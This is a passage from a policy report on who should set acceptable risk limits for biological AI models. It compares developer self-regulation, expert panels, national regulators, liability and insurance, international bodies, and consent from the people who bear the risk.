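| European Union | Code of Practice | Voluntary | General-purpose models with systemic risk only |
| California | SB 53 | Law | None at present; limit of 10²⁶ operations |
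| New York | RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | None at present; same limit |
| CAISI and NIST | Draft guidance on misuse | Voluntary | Discusses chemical and biological misuse |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | Law | Possible before publication, generally not after |
| White House | June 2026 executive order | Voluntary framework | Aimed at leading AI models |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act | Proposal | None at present under the July version |
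| US Congress | MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Aimed at frontier AI; depends on final definitions |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Research and partnerships | No regulatory powers announced | Will use biological models |
| Member countries | Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty | Use for weapons, not release for research |
| NTI and Concordia AI | Working group on evaluation | None | Advice on testing |
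| Universities and companies | Release decisions | Their own choice | All models they develop |
| Funders, journals and platforms | Grant, editorial and hosting conditions | Binding on those who use them | Varies |

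## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Where no law applies, the developer of a biological model decides how much risk everyone else must bear. Expert bodies, national regulators, courts and insurers, or an international body could decide instead. Developers know the models best and governments have authority over the public, but none of them has all the knowledge, authority and reach needed for the decision.

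### Developers

Those who favor leaving the decision to developers argue that developers understand their models and can act faster than a government. They also assume that developers will use this knowledge in the public's interest. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures worked through a fictional pandemic in which extremists used biological design tools to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. The participants broadly agreed that developers in universities and companies should take the lead on norms and best practices. They cited DNA suppliers as a precedent, because these companies began screening orders voluntarily, partly to reduce their legal exposure.

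The assumption about motives is the weak point, because a developer gains revenue, citations or reputation from releasing a model, while most of the harm would fall on strangers. Several participants in the exercise warned that codes of conduct can become "security theater". Some also worried that AI would advance faster than scientists could agree on norms and enforce them.

The best evidence on the standards that firms set for themselves comes from general-purpose models. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each criterion a score from 0% to 100% and weighted four areas equally:

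| Area | Median score | Highest company score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

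No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of likelihood and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability at which that harm would become unacceptable. No company documented how it chose its limit, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. Senior executives usually made the final decision, as at OpenAI, whose framework made its leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks".

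Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company would score well for promises it does not keep. SaferAI, where they work, helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic and Google have updated their frameworks since the assessment.

A defender of self-regulation could reply that nobody yet knows how to set a numerical limit. The scores partly support this, since even combining every company's best practices would give only 39% for risk analysis. But the same combination would give 75% for governance, and companies need no new science to set up a board risk committee or appoint an internal auditor. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments also weakened. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI dropped a promise of outside testing of its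 safeguards.

The White House accord of September 2026 addresses some of these gaps. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The voluntary terms cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Panjabi points out, companies still largely decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

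University groups, which build most biological models, have not signed the accord. They face less commercial pressure, but scientists advance their careers by publishing work that others use. Few groups have anyone whose job is to argue against a release.

### Experts

A risk limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk, and few people understand both biology and AI well enough to try. But choosing the limit is a value judgement, so their expertise alone does not mean they should choose it.

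Unelected economists set interest rates at central banks, but legislators usually give the bank its goal, and the public can see whether inflation rises. Supporters of expert control can cite this as a precedent, but if a biosecurity panel chose too loose a limit, people might not find out until a pandemic began.

Experts are better placed to identify warning signs. According to RAND, participants in the Paris workshop it held with NTI saw if-then triggers as useful even when fully estimating the risk is impractical. NTI reports that they wanted technical experts to agree on red lines, meaning capabilities that pose unacceptable biological risks, and then to build political support for them. This order makes sense if politicians can change the red lines as well as endorse them.

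The field is also small, so agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it looks. NTI's chief executive, Ernest Moniz, co-chaired the Munich exercise and advised the project behind *Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer Center report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. Beth Cameron of Brown University took part in the exercise and contributed to the report.

### National regulators

A legislature can require people to bear a risk, and voters can replace the legislators if they disagree. A regulator acting under the legislature's laws therefore has an authority that companies and experts lack. Regulators currently lack the staff to assess biological models and the right to inspect them. Governments can fix both problems with money and legislation, but a company cannot acquire public authority that way.

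Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that Congress require binding national standards that sort biological AI tools into risk tiers, much like biosafety levels, and set access conditions for each tier. Federal agencies would also set mandatory standards for releasing a model's weights and training code and for allowing users to fine-tune it. Developers of the most advanced design tools would have to complete a documented assessment of dual-use risks before releasing the weights.

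They also want the government to build a secure platform with user checks and monitoring, where developers could host their models. This would give officials much better access and relieve university groups of work they cannot afford. However, an agency that ran the platform would have an interest in keeping models on it. The US faced a similar conflict in nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. An agency that does not run the platform should decide which biological models need restrictions.

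The Belfer recommendations don't set an acceptable level of risk for each tier. Congress could set that level itself by writing a maximum likelihood for each scale of disaster into law, and leave the regulator to work out the corresponding capability thresholds. This would also help with the objection, raised by participants in the Munich exercise, that regulation moves too slowly, because the regulator could update the thresholds every few months without asking Congress to reconsider how many deaths are tolerable.

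Regulators have their own bias toward refusing approval. The public will blame an official who approves a model that contributes to a pandemic, but few people will notice if a refusal delays a vaccine by two years. A law could counter this with deadlines, a right of appeal and a duty to publish the estimated harm from each refusal.

Until Congress acts, agencies could make meeting baseline safety requirements a condition of federal grants, contracts and cloud credits, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose. They suggest that developers who exceed the baseline could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. They argue that firms that pay for safety are currently at a disadvantage against competitors that do not.

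### Agreeing on the response before the alarm

A regulator with the authority to stop a release may still hesitate if nobody has agreed on what counts as an emergency. Panjabi describes a decision from 2023, when bird flu infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because the team had agreed beforehand that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

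Panjabi proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. This calls for independent testing of models before deployment.
- An AI-generated sequence of concern appears in an order to a DNA supplier or in an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to watermark and trace designs.
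- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

These are better triggers than a model answering a dangerous question, because they concern what people can do in a laboratory. But most of the actions are preparations that have to be in place before a trigger occurs. For instance, nobody could reliably recognise an AI-generated sequence in an order unless the tracing system already existed. A standard would also need to specify who declares that a trigger has occurred and what that person may then stop. In 2023 the question went to a White House team that could take it straight to the president, but a university biosafety committee that noticed the first sign of trouble would have no such route.

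### Courts and insurers

Liability is a way to avoid choosing a limit. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a financial reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Insurers would strengthen this incentive by charging careful developers less and refusing to cover reckless ones. This works only if courts can identify who caused the harm and that party can pay for it.

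In the US, a victim would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. State law mostly governs such cases, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect judges and juries to struggle with them. One of the two ways they discuss for a new law to help would follow SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer that skipped required tests or had no written safety plan would be presumed negligent unless it could show otherwise, while one that had followed an adequate plan in good faith would have a defence.

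A "reasonable care" standard still leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable. The standard in SB 1047 drew on the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a court would judge companies partly by rules that companies had written. The other approach, strict liability, would hold even careful developers liable for harm, so the court would not need to define reasonable care.

Neither approach works if the developer cannot pay. In the invented example used throughout this report, a model with safeguards adds a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the damages would be $1 trillion, or an expected $20 million a year. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. For a research group with $10 million, the expected loss is $200 a year. Neither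 would have much financial reason to spend more than its own expected loss on safety, even though society would benefit from spending up to $20 million a year.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. American nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, and if an accident's damages exceeded that amount, they would all contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. That would still cover less than 2% of the damages in the example. A pool also needs a list of its members, which is easy to compile for licensed reactors but much harder for more than a thousand biological models that anyone can copy and modify.

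NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (October 2026) describes further problems. The developer knows the model, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the experiment, so it may be unclear who could best have prevented the harm. If an infection spreads abroad, it may also be unclear which country's courts or which insurance policy applies. The size of the loss depends partly on how quickly others detect and contain the outbreak, which an insurer cannot judge from the developer's precautions.

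Liability should work better for smaller accidents, such as contamination that closes one laboratory, because the insurer can pay and may have past claims to learn from. For catastrophes, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat liability as a backstop to safety requirements that apply before release. They also propose protecting the safest firms from some lawsuits. This would give more influence to whoever writes the requirements, because meeting them would reduce what a victim could claim.

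### An international body

A pandemic could reach every country, so a body that represented every country would have the strongest claim to set the limit. A shared limit would also prevent developers from moving to wherever the rules were weakest. But no existing body could enforce one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Participants in the Munich exercise thought that both the convention and the World Health Organization (WHO) lacked the technical expertise and flexibility to deal with AI. They were also reluctant to create a new regime, and preferred an international forum where countries could discuss risk thresholds and red lines.

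RAND lists similar proposals from the Paris workshop: unified safety frameworks, "coalitions of the willing" that could start without everyone, and contact points at the WHO and United Nations institutes. The two expert groups' views on the WHO are compatible, because hosting discussions takes much less expertise than judging a model.

Even discussion is difficult. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had rejected cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. Unofficial channels may be more realistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts, several of whom thought scientific meetings and informal talks could establish norms while formal diplomacy moved slowly.

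An international body without inspectors could still be useful if it proposed a common limit and each country enforced it. Large markets can also spread their rules abroad. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that operate in the EU. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want American rules to be compatible with the EU's approach and suggest developing common standards through the G7 and the OECD. Such rules would work best for companies that sell access to a hosted model. They would do little about a university in a country without them that gave its model's weights away, because people everywhere could download the weights.

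Panjabi reports that Anthropic's chief executive has asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Even with such a ban, developers would still need a rule about which models they may publish.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Nobody can ask eight billion people whether they accept the risk from a biological model. Requiring unanimous consent would also let any one person veto research that might start an outbreak, including work on vaccines. Elected representatives usually consent on people's behalf instead, but no country's legislature answers to most of the people a pandemic would threaten.

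Counting only domestic deaths could badly distort a national limit. The US has about 4% of the world's population. If an engineered virus killed the same share of people in every country, an agency that counted only American deaths could approve a model that added 50 expected deaths a year worldwide under a limit of 2 a year. Congress could prevent this by requiring the agency to count deaths abroad equally. The US could do this without a treaty, though foreigners would still have no vote.

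Someone who favours a looser limit could argue that each person's share of the risk is tiny. Two expected deaths a year, spread across the world's population, is a risk of 1 in 4 billion per person, which is 4,000 times lower than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. Most people take much larger risks for small conveniences. This argument is reasonable to make to someone who will have access to the resulting medicines, but less convincing to someone who will not.

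Sharing the benefits would make the exchange fairer. For example, a government could approve a risky vaccine design model only if poorer countries got the resulting vaccines at cost. Strict limits can also be unfair. Participants in the Munich exercise warned that excessive restrictions could widen the gap between countries in science and pandemic preparedness. A country may have no say in whether a model is released or restricted, so consultation before setting a limit should cover both decisions.

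### Approving a limit that is partly secret

Representatives also need to know what they are approving, even if the tests have to stay confidential. A legislature can debate the risk limit openly, because an attacker learns nothing useful from a law that caps the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people.

Under this approach, an easy test could undermine a strict goal without the public noticing. A review panel with security clearance could check the tests against the goal, but its members might come from the same small circle of experts who designed the tests. Clearance rules would also exclude most foreigners, even though they would make up most of a pandemic's victims.

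The two approaches work better together. Several participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable wanted public findings for democratic accountability and protected channels for sensitive details. A panel could publish its votes and the number of models that passed or failed without describing any capability. If the votes showed that three of nine members thought the tests were too weak, legislators would know to question those members in a closed session. Some members should come from outside biology and AI, because deciding how large a margin of safety to require is partly a value judgement.

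Governments often release secret records after a few decades so that the public can judge past decisions. That would be a poor remedy here, because a description of a dangerous capability might still help an attacker 30 years later. Adding some foreign members to the panel would be more practical, since allied governments already share secret intelligence. The panel would still leave out many of the countries with the weakest health systems, which a pandemic might hit hardest.
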